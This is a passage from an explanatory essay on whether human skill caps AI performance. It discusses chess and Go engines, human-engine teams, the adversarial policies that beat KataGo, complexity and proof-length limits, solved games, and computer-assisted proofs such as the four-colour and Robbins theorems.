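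The new style doesn't seem to have made the best players more accurate. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million moves by elite players, including the top twenty in the world, from 1985 to 2021. The players' decisions improved fairly steadily throughout, and the arrival of neural-network engines made no significant difference to the very best. Chess players may have had less left to gain, because by then they had been learning from superhuman engines for more than a decade, whereas Go players had nothing comparable before 2017. Anicker suggests that chess players now deliberately avoid the engine's preferred lines to confuse opponents who have memorised them. If so, a study that judges moves with an engine would count a good practical decision as a mistake.

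### People and engines as a team

Kasparov accused IBM in 1997 of letting a strong human player help Deep Blue during its match against him. He never proved it, but the suspicion was reasonable, because a grandmaster could still have improved the machine's play. Engines of that period calculated far better than people but evaluated quiet positions badly. A year later Kasparov tried "advanced chess", in which both players may consult an engine. He had recently beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without engines, but their match with engines ended 3–3, because the engines largely cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

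In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Teams generally did better than engines playing alone, including the specialised chess machine Hydra. Kasparov later concluded that a good method of working with the machines mattered more than the strength of either the person or the computer.

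The amateurs apparently contributed by choosing which positions their engines should examine and comparing the answers. This is close to what the policy network does in AlphaZero's search. Part of the teams' advantage may also have come from running several different engines, since one can catch errors that another misses. So it is hard to say how much of the result was due to human judgement of chess.

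According to Anicker, by 2017 human intervention could only make an engine play worse. The evidence is mainly the opinion of strong players. In 2024, a former challenger for the world title recalled that about ten years earlier he would happily have used an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge to play against a supercomputer. Now he was unsure whether he would add anything even to a supercomputer. Vincent Keymer, one of the world's top twenty players, has said that people can no longer correct engines.

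Correspondence chess should be a better test, because players have days for each move and may use engines, though nearly all top-level games now end in draws. If human judgement regularly found wins that engines overlooked, the best players should win more often. But even a very good human partner can't force a win against an opponent whose engine makes no serious mistakes. A fairer experiment would match a person using an engine against the same engine alone, on the same hardware, starting from unbalanced openings to reduce the number of draws.

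For about twenty years after Deep Blue, a grandmaster's judgement remained useful to engines. If engines led only because they calculate faster, one might expect it to be useful still, so the apparent end of its usefulness suggests that engines have caught up in judgement too. This isn't proof, because an engine that searches enough positions can make up for a weak evaluation. A human partner would then have nothing to add, even if they judged each single position better than the engine did.

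Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that people can use tools to "subsume other intelligences into our own". They accept that in chess this means deferring to the engine. People can still contribute knowledge of the opponent. When grandmasters prepare for a game, they reject some of the engine's best lines as too complicated for a person to play, and choose objectively weaker moves that are more likely to trouble a human opponent.

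## Where do people still see more than the engines?

The strongest chess and Go engines badly misjudge some positions that an amateur can judge correctly. The most striking cases come from Go, where a strong amateur learned to beat KataGo in nearly every game, even after giving KataGo a large head start. A program can therefore win almost every ordinary game and still evaluate some positions worse than people do.

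### A weak program that beat KataGo

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is permanently safe, or alive, if it encloses two separate empty points called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is telling which groups are alive, and in ordinary positions KataGo does this extremely well.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions where KataGo fails. They trained an adversary program much as KataGo had been trained, but it played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of against itself. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing random moves against an early, weak version of KataGo, and faced a stronger version each time it began to win.

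The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which found a weakness in KataGo's judgement of the game itself.

The new adversary builds a small group for KataGo to surround with a ring of stones, then encloses the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

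The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It still won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than any person. KataGo's results improved only slowly with more search. The adversary won 82% of fifty games at a million positions per move and 72% of another fifty at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

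Apart from this one trick, the adversary plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a Go website. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that head start, a professional would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time.

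A machine found the weakness, so people can take only part of the credit. KataGo had been public for about three years and many professionals studied with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had previously exploited its trouble with rings. People were better at understanding the weakness once they had seen it.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, explains why in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds at least two of them, the eye is false and won't keep the group alive. The rule fails for a ring, because stones that look cut off from each other at the eye are connected around the other side. Wu says people can find this confusing too, but usually understand it quickly once somebody explains it. Rings are rare in training, so networks apply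 patterns that work for ordinary groups, and they need many examples to improve.

### Three defences

In December 2022 Wu began using positions with rings as starting points for some of KataGo's training games. These games made up only 0.08% of the total at first, but later networks hardly ever lost to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network.

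Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's defence on later networks and tried two other defences. In the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer. KataGo's network worked mainly by combining information from neighbouring points, so Wu suspected that it had learned a local rule that failed for large groups. A transformer can relate any two points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues' transformer won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness.

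| Network attacked | Positions it examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers trained a new adversary for each defended network, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. (The 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.) The defences made attacks harder. Another adversary, which Tseng and colleagues trained from an early stage against the nine-round version, won 81% of games when its opponent examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Still, each defence worked reliably only against attacks the network had already encountered, and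 the new rings hardly looked different from the old ones to a person.

They also found a weakness unrelated to rings (*Beyond the Board*, 2024). KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, predicting that it can recapture. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move, although the method worked less well against longer searches.

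Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Rings can vary in size, in the number of eyes and in the fights around them, and he expects KataGo always to misjudge some combination. Training on blind spots continued through 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, a page on KataGo's website. In 2026 KataGo itself adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says they make "fewer misreads in complicated fights". That claim is about ordinary games, and nobody seems to have published an attack on the new networks. Since the earlier transformer was vulnerable, a newly trained adversary would probably still beat them in some games.

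KataGo also makes mistakes in quiet positions that no adversary has set up. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested it on 22 endgame problems from a mathematics book. White can win each one by half a point with perfect play, and a special-purpose program can solve them exactly by splitting the board into independent regions. KataGo chose a winning move in 74% of the problems when it examined 100 positions per move. Longer searches raised its success rate at first and then lowered it. In one problem with a single winning move, it still preferred a losing move after examining more than 200,000 positions. Nobody gave people the same test, so the results don't show that people would do better. But the exact program relies on a mathematical theory of endgames that people worked out, and KataGo's training did not make its judgements as reliable as that program's.

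### A blocked position in chess

Chess engines have trouble with positions where one side has far more pieces but can't use them. The example below comes from *Diversifying AI* (2023). Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's, with K for king, R for rook, B for bishop and P for pawn. It is White's turn.

```
8  .  .  b  .  r  r  .  .
7  .  p  .  p  .  r  .  k
6  .  P  p  P  p  .  .  r
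5  .  .  P  .  P  p  .  r
4  .  .  .  .  .  P  p  .
3  .  .  .  K  .  .  P  p
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  P
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Each side has seven pawns, and Black also has five rooks and a bishop, worth 28 pawns by the usual count. Yet the game is a draw. Each pawn stands directly in front of an enemy pawn, so none can advance, and they form a wall from the b-file to the h-file. The only way around the wall is down the a-file, which a rook can reach only along the top row. Black's own bishop blocks that row and can't move because Black's pawns on b7 and d7 hem it in. Black can offer a rook to one of White's pawns to open a path, but White can ignore the offer and keep moving the king.

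An engine that counts pieces scores this position as an easy win for Black, and search doesn't correct the error. White has seven legal moves and Black has fifteen replies, but the pieces and the wall stay the same whatever they play, so the engine scores the end of every line just as highly for Black. Search can find the draw only by reaching the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If the number of legal moves stayed the same, there would be about 10¹⁰¹ sequences of that length. Many of them lead to the same positions, but an engine normally stops far short of the fiftieth move. A person can see in a few steps that the wall holds, which covers all the sequences at once.

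Stockfish makes this kind of mistake, according to the blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. In a similar position, where White has useless extra rooks, it scored White as clearly winning until its search could reach the fifty-move draw. The blogger also met the problem in an ordinary puzzle. After hours of work, he and a friend concluded that a ten-move line led to a draw. The engine had called it a win, but changed its evaluation when they played through the moves.

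Such positions sometimes arise in games between engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game that Leela saved from a lost position by building a fortress, a setup that the opponent can't break into. After searching 11 billion nodes, Stockfish still rated itself 7 pawns ahead. For more than 100 moves its evaluation stayed above 3 pawns, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. Leela's larger network handled the position better with far less search, so this isn't a weakness of machines in general. But the blogger reports that Leela does no better than Stockfish on the blocked positions he tried.

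It isn't clear whether Stockfish 18 and 19 still make these mistakes. The developers accept a change only if it passes tests in games between versions of Stockfish, and fortresses are rare in those games. A commenter on the blog post thinks a version that recognises fortresses would be fairly easy to build but slightly weaker overall. Another mentions recent progress. Stockfish seldom loses more than half a point through this mistake, since an engine that wrongly evaluates a blocked position as winning usually still draws it.

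### Is strength a single scale?

If an amateur can beat KataGo and KataGo can beat every professional, a single number can't fully describe how strong each is. In a 2025 short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligence, mocks a man who takes this idea too far. Mr. Humman, a club player in a small town, believes he has reached the top tier of chess, where everyone has different strengths and nobody is really better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting international master rated 2400. A young woman points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 to have those odds, and he replies that a simple number can't sum up a player like him.

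Humman loses and blames luck. He is impressed by how quickly the master moves while playing other games and editing an essay. He accepts that a professional can keep getting faster, but thinks there are only so many truths to learn about chess. This is the ceiling thesis applied to two people, and the reader can see that it is wrong. The master tells Humman that he has no feeling for where the board will be in five or fifteen moves. Humman then proposes playing as a team to make up for each other's weaknesses.

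Humman is partly right about styles. Three players can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that such cycles are common among middling strategies and rare among the best ones. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the number of cycles.

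Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the wide part exists. Suppose two programs use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following. They can then look up which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. If each player can send n bits of information before the result is settled, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down). Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47. Go allows at least 1,000, so its longest cycle contains at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody who wanted to win would play most of these. The narrow tip is a hypothesis, which the paper supports with measurements from nine games. Cycles must stop mattering in perfect play, because chess and Go each have a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

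KataGo doesn't fit the spinning top well, because it beats human amateurs, they beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues also define a strict version of the top, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle can't span such layers, so KataGo and the amateurs would have to share one. Elo ratings don't fit the cycle well either. A score of 97% puts the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, which would make it one of the strongest Go players ever, yet amateurs beat it.

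A rating predicts results well among players who try to play good moves. It predicts results much less well when an opponent has studied one player's mistakes and plays only to provoke them. Humman is right that a rating leaves something out, but that doesn't make him the master's equal in an ordinary game.

### Playing KataGo without a trick

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in a more ordinary contest in July 2026, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, a Korean newspaper article. But he started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese report on the second game. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had twenty seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly but won the second by 4½ points. In that game he chose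 an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, and tried to protect his lead.

A two-stone handicap made for a fairly even contest, as in the earlier handicap matches, while Pelrine could give KataGo a nine-stone handicap and win. Despite KataGo's record, Pelrine's wins are evidence against the claim that it understands Go better than people in every respect. KataGo had played many millions of games without learning something about rings that a person can grasp from a few examples.

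KataGo's trouble with rings is little evidence for a human-level ceiling, because people don't share it. KataGo also still plays better than people in other positions. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network, which still lost to the ring attack, needs to examine only 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level. Chess masters consider a similar number, so if the estimate is right, KataGo's lead over people in normal games can't come only from examining more positions.

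## Do limits shared by people and machines lie at the human level?

People don't share KataGo's trouble with rings, but other limits apply to both people and machines, and mathematicians have proved that several of them exist. These proofs support the ceiling thesis only if the best people are already close to the limits. They are close in a few games but far short in chess, where today's engines may be close.

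### How hard a board game can be

In his essay for Pebblebed, Adams bases his argument from hardness on problems like finding the shortest round trip. Nobody has proved that these problems cannot be solved quickly, but such proofs exist for some board games. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of a problem, so researchers imagine chess on an n-by-n board, with one king per side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. The problem is to decide who can force a win from any given position.

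In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on a growing board is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time, where a small increase in size can multiply the number of steps. A problem in the class is complete if a quick method for it would also give a quick method for every other problem in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no quick method, so chess on a growing board has none either. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine 2012) describes such results as among the few true lower bounds in complexity theory, because they hold whether or not P≠NP.

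Lichtenstein and Sipser proved the first such result for Go in *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980). They started with a game in which two players each set some of the variables in a logical formula to true or false. The first player tries to make the formula true, and the second tries to make it false. Lichtenstein and Sipser showed how to turn any such formula into a Go position where black stones surround a huge white group except at one gap, which leads into a network of narrow passages. At each fork, one of the players chooses the direction, which corresponds to choosing true or false. White's group survives only if it connects to a safe group. Black can force a win exactly when the first player can make the formula true, so deciding who can win a Go position is at least as hard as deciding who can win the formula game. In 1983, J. M. Robson proved that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete.

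Bläser and Czerner (2026) explain in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete* that these results depend on small details of the rules. If larger boards keep a version of the fifty-move rule, chess drops to PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody has proved that those problems need exponential time. If chess instead forbids repeated positions, it probably becomes even harder than before, because the players must keep track of all earlier positions. Go under Chinese rules also forbids repetition, and the paper makes the first progress in forty years on classifying it. Since these rules decide few real games, we can infer little from a game's class about how hard it is to play well.

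### From hardness to a ceiling

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes how one might argue from such theorems to a ceiling. The argument is that most important tasks are hard in this technical sense, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best reasoner would then solve only slightly larger cases than everyone else, gain only slightly more by doing so, and have only slightly more effect on the world.

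Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, used a similar argument to reassure mathematicians that machines would always leave them work. Gwern points out that Myhrvold's examples of what machines do well, chess and Go, are hard in the same technical sense. Naam applied the argument to AI that designs better AI. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence aimed for, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100%.

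When the work a problem takes grows exponentially with its size, a faster reasoner can solve only slightly larger cases, but one with a better method may solve much larger ones. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. Someone who can carry out 10¹⁵ steps can solve it up to a size of about 50, and someone a thousand times faster only up to about 60. A better method might need only 1.1ⁿ steps, which is still exponential, but 10¹⁵ steps would then be enough for a size of about 360. Two reasoners can therefore both be limited by exponential growth and still differ greatly in what they can solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, notes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than people have.

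The theorems also concern the worst case. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, whom Bläser and Czerner quote, suspected that the positions in their own proof would rarely come up in a sensible game. Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledged that their result does not necessarily apply to play from an empty board. In Hex, judging an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, but John Nash proved in a few lines, without identifying the winning moves, that the first player can always win from an empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy, because an extra stone never hurts.

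Real boards also have a fixed size, so in principle a finite table could list the best move in every position of ordinary chess or Go. The theorems therefore don't apply to these games. Such a table is impractical for chess, which has about 10⁴³ positions, according to Discover Magazine's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello*. A computer that handled a trillion trillion positions per second would need about 300 billion years to go through them all.

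But a game with many possibilities can still be easy, as Fraenkel later argued using nim. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, a player can win by writing the sizes in binary, as 011, 101 and 111, and always leaving an even number of ones in every column. The right-hand column has three ones, so the player takes one object from the heap of 7, which becomes 110. Any move the opponent makes will leave some column odd, and the player can always correct it. Anyone who learns this rule can play perfectly, however large the heaps are. The ceiling thesis is therefore true of nim, because a machine can play faster than a careful person who knows the rule but can't play better.

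For many hard problems, a nearly perfect answer is enough. Programs have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 points, and a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest one. According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of people or AI, because its results are mainly about exact methods that must work in every case.

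That probably goes too far. When Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that a problem's complexity class is still a decent guide to its difficulty, especially for typical cases and approximate answers. But even a theorem about typical cases would show only how much work a good answer takes, not how close people already are to giving one. Raye, who lists many other limits that hold for every reasoner, grants that there is "a great deal of room above us".

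### Limits on proof

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a system of axioms covers basic arithmetic, never proves a contradiction, and has axioms that a program could list, then it leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every formula of basic logic, whether it has a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* gives their formulations. A program can list all possible proofs one after another and will eventually find a proof if there is one, but if there is none, it may search forever.

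Neither theorem puts the limit at the human level. To recognise that one of Gödel's unprovable statements is true, a mathematician relies on assumptions beyond the original system, and a machine can adopt the same assumptions. Many attempts to apply Gödel's theorems elsewhere in philosophy are controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

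Gödel thought machines might take over some of mathematicians' work despite undecidability. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss (2021) discusses in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, he asked how many steps the best possible machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the number grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. One would choose n so large that, if no proof of that length existed, further thought would be pointless. Gödel considered such slow growth quite possible. Buss argues against it because he thinks mathematics is inherently difficult, even for people and machines working together. Even if Buss is right, a machine could still find many more proofs than people can.

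Gödel also stated a theorem about the length of proofs, now called the speed-up theorem. First-order arithmetic makes general statements about numbers, second-order arithmetic also makes them about sets of numbers, and each further level adds sets of the previous kind. Many statements have proofs at two neighbouring levels. For a statement φ of this kind, let L(φ) be the number of steps in its shortest proof at the lower level, and H(φ) the number at the higher level. The theorem rules out any computable function g for which

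L(φ) ≤ g(H(φ))

holds for every φ. If g(n) is 2ⁿ, for example, some statement has a proof of n steps at the higher level but none with 2ⁿ steps or fewer at the lower level. The same is true for any faster-growing g that a computer can calculate.

The philosopher George Boolos found a simple example of how much a richer language can shorten a proof. It uses a function f that starts out as f(1, y) = 2y, f(2, y) = 2^y and f(3, y) = a tower of y twos, each the exponent of the one below. Then f(3, 4) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. Suppose the number 1 has some property, and whenever a number has it, the next number has it too. Then f(5, 5) must have the property, but a proof that goes up one number at a time needs more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Boolos showed that in first-order systems that can't introduce lemmas, no proof is much shorter.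 He found a short proof in second-order logic that uses sets containing 1 and, for every number in them, the next number.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave this problem to programs that search for proofs automatically. The programs failed on their own, but when the researchers added one or two definitions of such sets, several found a short proof, including the lemmas that Boolos had worked out by hand. One solved a version of the problem in milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes a person supplying the definition and the programs finding the rest of the proof.

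A faster computer would not have helped a program that lacked the definition. So even if people and machines share the same limits on proof, either could still have an enormous advantage from better reasoning, not just faster reasoning. In this case a person supplied the decisive idea. It isn't clear how often such large differences in proof length occur in ordinary mathematics, since mathematicians already work in very strong systems.

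### Solved games and tablebases

The room for improvement above the best human play is easiest to measure in solved games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if both players play perfectly (Ismail, 2022, *Political economy of superhuman AI*). The best human player was already close to that standard. In 1992 the champion Marion Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33 against Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team had built. Even a perfect opponent would probably have drawn most of its games with him.

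Othello is also a draw with perfect play, as Hiroki Takizawa showed in 2023, but people fall much further short of perfect play in it. The world champion Takeshi Murakami lost all six of his games against the program Logistello in 1997. So the gap between human and perfect play differs greatly even between two solved games that are both draws.

Chess is solved only for positions with few pieces. To build a tablebase, a program starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions. The remaining positions are draws. Complete tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, compared with 32 at the start of a game. Nobody expects a full solution soon, according to *Solving chess*.

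If people were near the limit, the best players should play almost perfectly wherever a tablebase can check their moves. In the late 1970s Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, tried to win with a queen against a rook while a computer used a tablebase to defend. A perfect player would have won the rook or given checkmate within 31 moves, but Browne failed in 50. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

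More time for study did not always help. For more than a century, chess theory held that a knight could draw against two bishops from a certain defensive setup, and generations of players were able to analyse this five-piece ending at leisure. In 1983 Ken Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops win in almost every case, though it can take them 66 moves. The seven-piece wins of more than 500 moves are far harder. These examples are extreme, and grandmasters play most simple endings correctly, but they show that people were not at the limit even where it is known exactly.

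### Perfect Go

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and researchers have solved it only on very small boards. On a 5-by-5 board, Black can win the whole board by starting in the centre. Nobody knows how strong a perfect player would be on the full-size board.

Before AlphaGo, professionals guessed that they would need three or four handicap stones against a perfect player. If they were right, the best engines are still one or two stones short of perfect play. But the professionals had little to base this guess on, because they had never played anyone much stronger than themselves.

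KataGo's mistakes in the endgame problems that Husna and Müller gave it, and its trouble with rings, also suggest that the engines have room to improve. Neither result can be converted into a number of handicap stones, because an engine can make many small mistakes in ordinary games and still be far ahead of any human opponent.

### Perfect chess

Draws put a rough limit on the rating of perfect chess, because an engine that often draws against a perfect player can't be rated far below it. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, though nobody has proved it. The table gives the perfect player's rating lead if the engine loses every game it doesn't draw.

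| Share of games the engine draws | Perfect player's lead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 75% | 89 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 99% | 3 |

The top engines probably belong in the lower half of this table. A contributor to *ELO rating*, a Lichess forum discussion, expects that Stockfish with three minutes per move would draw most games from the normal starting position against any engine, even one from twenty years in the future. He says only engines more than 200 points below the top of the TCEC list regularly lose to Stockfish from balanced positions. In June 2023, Stockfish's developers stopped using balanced openings in their progress tests because so few games had a winner. Another contributor says that every game in one correspondence world championship final was drawn, except those of a player who had died.

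A third contributor objected that earlier rounds of correspondence championships still have winners, but the games he linked to were from 2017 to 2020, mostly before Stockfish adopted a neural network. A better objection is that two engines may draw because both overlook the same winning move, which a perfect player would find. In Kominek's experiments, newer versions of Stockfish drew against copies of themselves with much larger node budgets, which is some evidence against this. But the copies used the same evaluation, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

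The best engines are rated about 3600 to 3800 on the usual lists. If they could draw at least three quarters of their games against a perfect player, that player would be rated no higher than about 3700 to 3900, which is roughly 800 to 1,000 points above Carlsen's record. Even under Laskos's rule that engine ratings exaggerate differences, the gap would be more than 500 points.

Even so, perfect play doesn't have a single rating. A program that followed a complete tablebase would know only whether each move wins, draws or loses, so it would have no reason to prefer a drawing move that is hard to answer over one that is easy. Against Carlsen it might score worse than Stockfish, which keeps looking for an advantage. To get the highest rating, a player would need both perfect knowledge of chess and a good sense of where people go wrong.

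The engines also have more room to improve in unbalanced positions. In the 2026 TCEC final, Stockfish and Reckless played each of fifty openings twice, once from each side. Two perfect players would split the points evenly in every pair of games, because each would get the same result from the better side. Stockfish finished 18 points ahead. It can gain at most two points on its opponent in a pair, so Reckless, the second-best engine in the world, must have made a mistake that changed the result in at least nine of the openings. Stockfish probably isn't perfect either.

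Chess may well have a ceiling near the level of today's engines, at least for games that start from the normal position. That ceiling is far above the best people, who lose to those engines almost every time. Grandmasters can be well below it even though almost all their moves are good enough, because small differences in error rate add up over a game. If one player avoids a losing mistake on 98% of moves and another on 99.9%, the first gets through fifty moves without a losing mistake only 36% of the time, compared with 95% for the second.

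## How did computers prove theorems before 2026?

Before 2026, computers had settled several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer, usually by working through far more cases than a person could. The main exception was a 1996 proof, only a few lines long, that people had missed for about sixty years. In 2024 and 2025, programs that learn to prove theorems did as well as medal winners at the leading mathematics competition for school students, but not as well as its best contestants.

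### Formal proofs

Mathematicians leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in, which can make a long proof very hard to check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls, had 300 pages of text and about 40,000 lines of computer code. As Hales recalls in *Formal Proof* (2008), the referees found no mistakes in the parts they checked but ran out of energy before they could certify the whole proof. He then set out to write a formal proof, which includes every step and derives each one from axioms by fixed rules, so a proof assistant can check it.

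Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a very short example, which looks like this as a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions P and Q, if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Here the function takes a pair, a proof of P (hp) and a proof of Q (hq), and returns them in the opposite order. If the right side were ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, Lean would reject the proof, because the first item must be a proof of Q and hp is a proof of P.

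A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, does this checking. Bugs in the tools that help people write proofs do no harm, because the kernel checks whatever those tools produce. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines of code. According to Hales, users of the best systems had found three to five bugs in each over 15 to 20 years. He knew of only one proof retracted because of a bug, and that bug was in a lesser system. But a kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

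Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Suppose a proof has twenty steps and there are ten plausible choices at each step. A checker only has to follow the twenty steps it is given, but a program looking for the proof has 10²⁰ possible sequences to search. In practice there are even more choices, because a step can introduce any new definition or intermediate result.

### Checking cases

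The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie noticed this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England, as Thomas writes in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but nobody spotted the mistake in it for ten years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the theorem in 1976.

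Their argument starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and taking the smallest of them. It can't contain a region with three sides. If it did, one could merge that region with a neighbour and colour the smaller map with four colours. The region's three neighbours would use at most three of them, which leaves one for the region itself. A similar argument rules out four sides. If three regions meet at every corner, a map with F regions has an average of

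6 − 12/F

sides per region. This is less than six, so some region must have five sides or fewer. The five-sided case is the one that Kempe got wrong.

Appel and Haken replaced the five-sided region with a long list of larger patterns. They showed that every map of this kind contains at least one of these patterns, and that the smallest map needing five colours can't contain any. In an article also called *Formal Proof*, Gonthier describes a simpler version of the proof from 1995 with 633 patterns, 137 of which require checking about 20 million cases each. A person checking one case per second without a break would need almost 90 years for those 137 alone.

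A person can't check the proof of the four color theorem by hand, as Lipton notes in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009). In 2005 Gonthier completed a formal proof with the proof assistant Coq. He proved that a program for checking billions of cases was correct, then ran the program inside Coq instead of writing out the cases.

The theorem's proof is a good example of a computer's speed advantage. Mathematicians devised the strategy over a century, and the computer did simple steps that a person could also do, given enough lifetimes. The proof is therefore compatible with the ceiling thesis.

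### A short proof that people had missed

In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins proposed a simpler set of rules for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y", and n(x) for "not x". Robbins assumed that the order and grouping of terms in a sum don't matter, and added one equation:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

It is easy to check that ordinary logic obeys this equation. The hard question is whether everything that obeys it must be a Boolean algebra. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts that Robbins could not find a proof, and neither could Edward Huntington, whose longer equation he was trying to replace. The logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem too. In the early 1980s a student named Winker reduced it to finding two elements C and D for which

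n(C + D) = n(C)

On 10 October 1996 EQP, a program that McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that such elements always exist. The proof took about eight days on one processor and used 30 megabytes of memory. EQP was a general-purpose program for reasoning about equations. McCune gave it the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such C and D exist, and it combined equations to derive new ones until it reached a contradiction.

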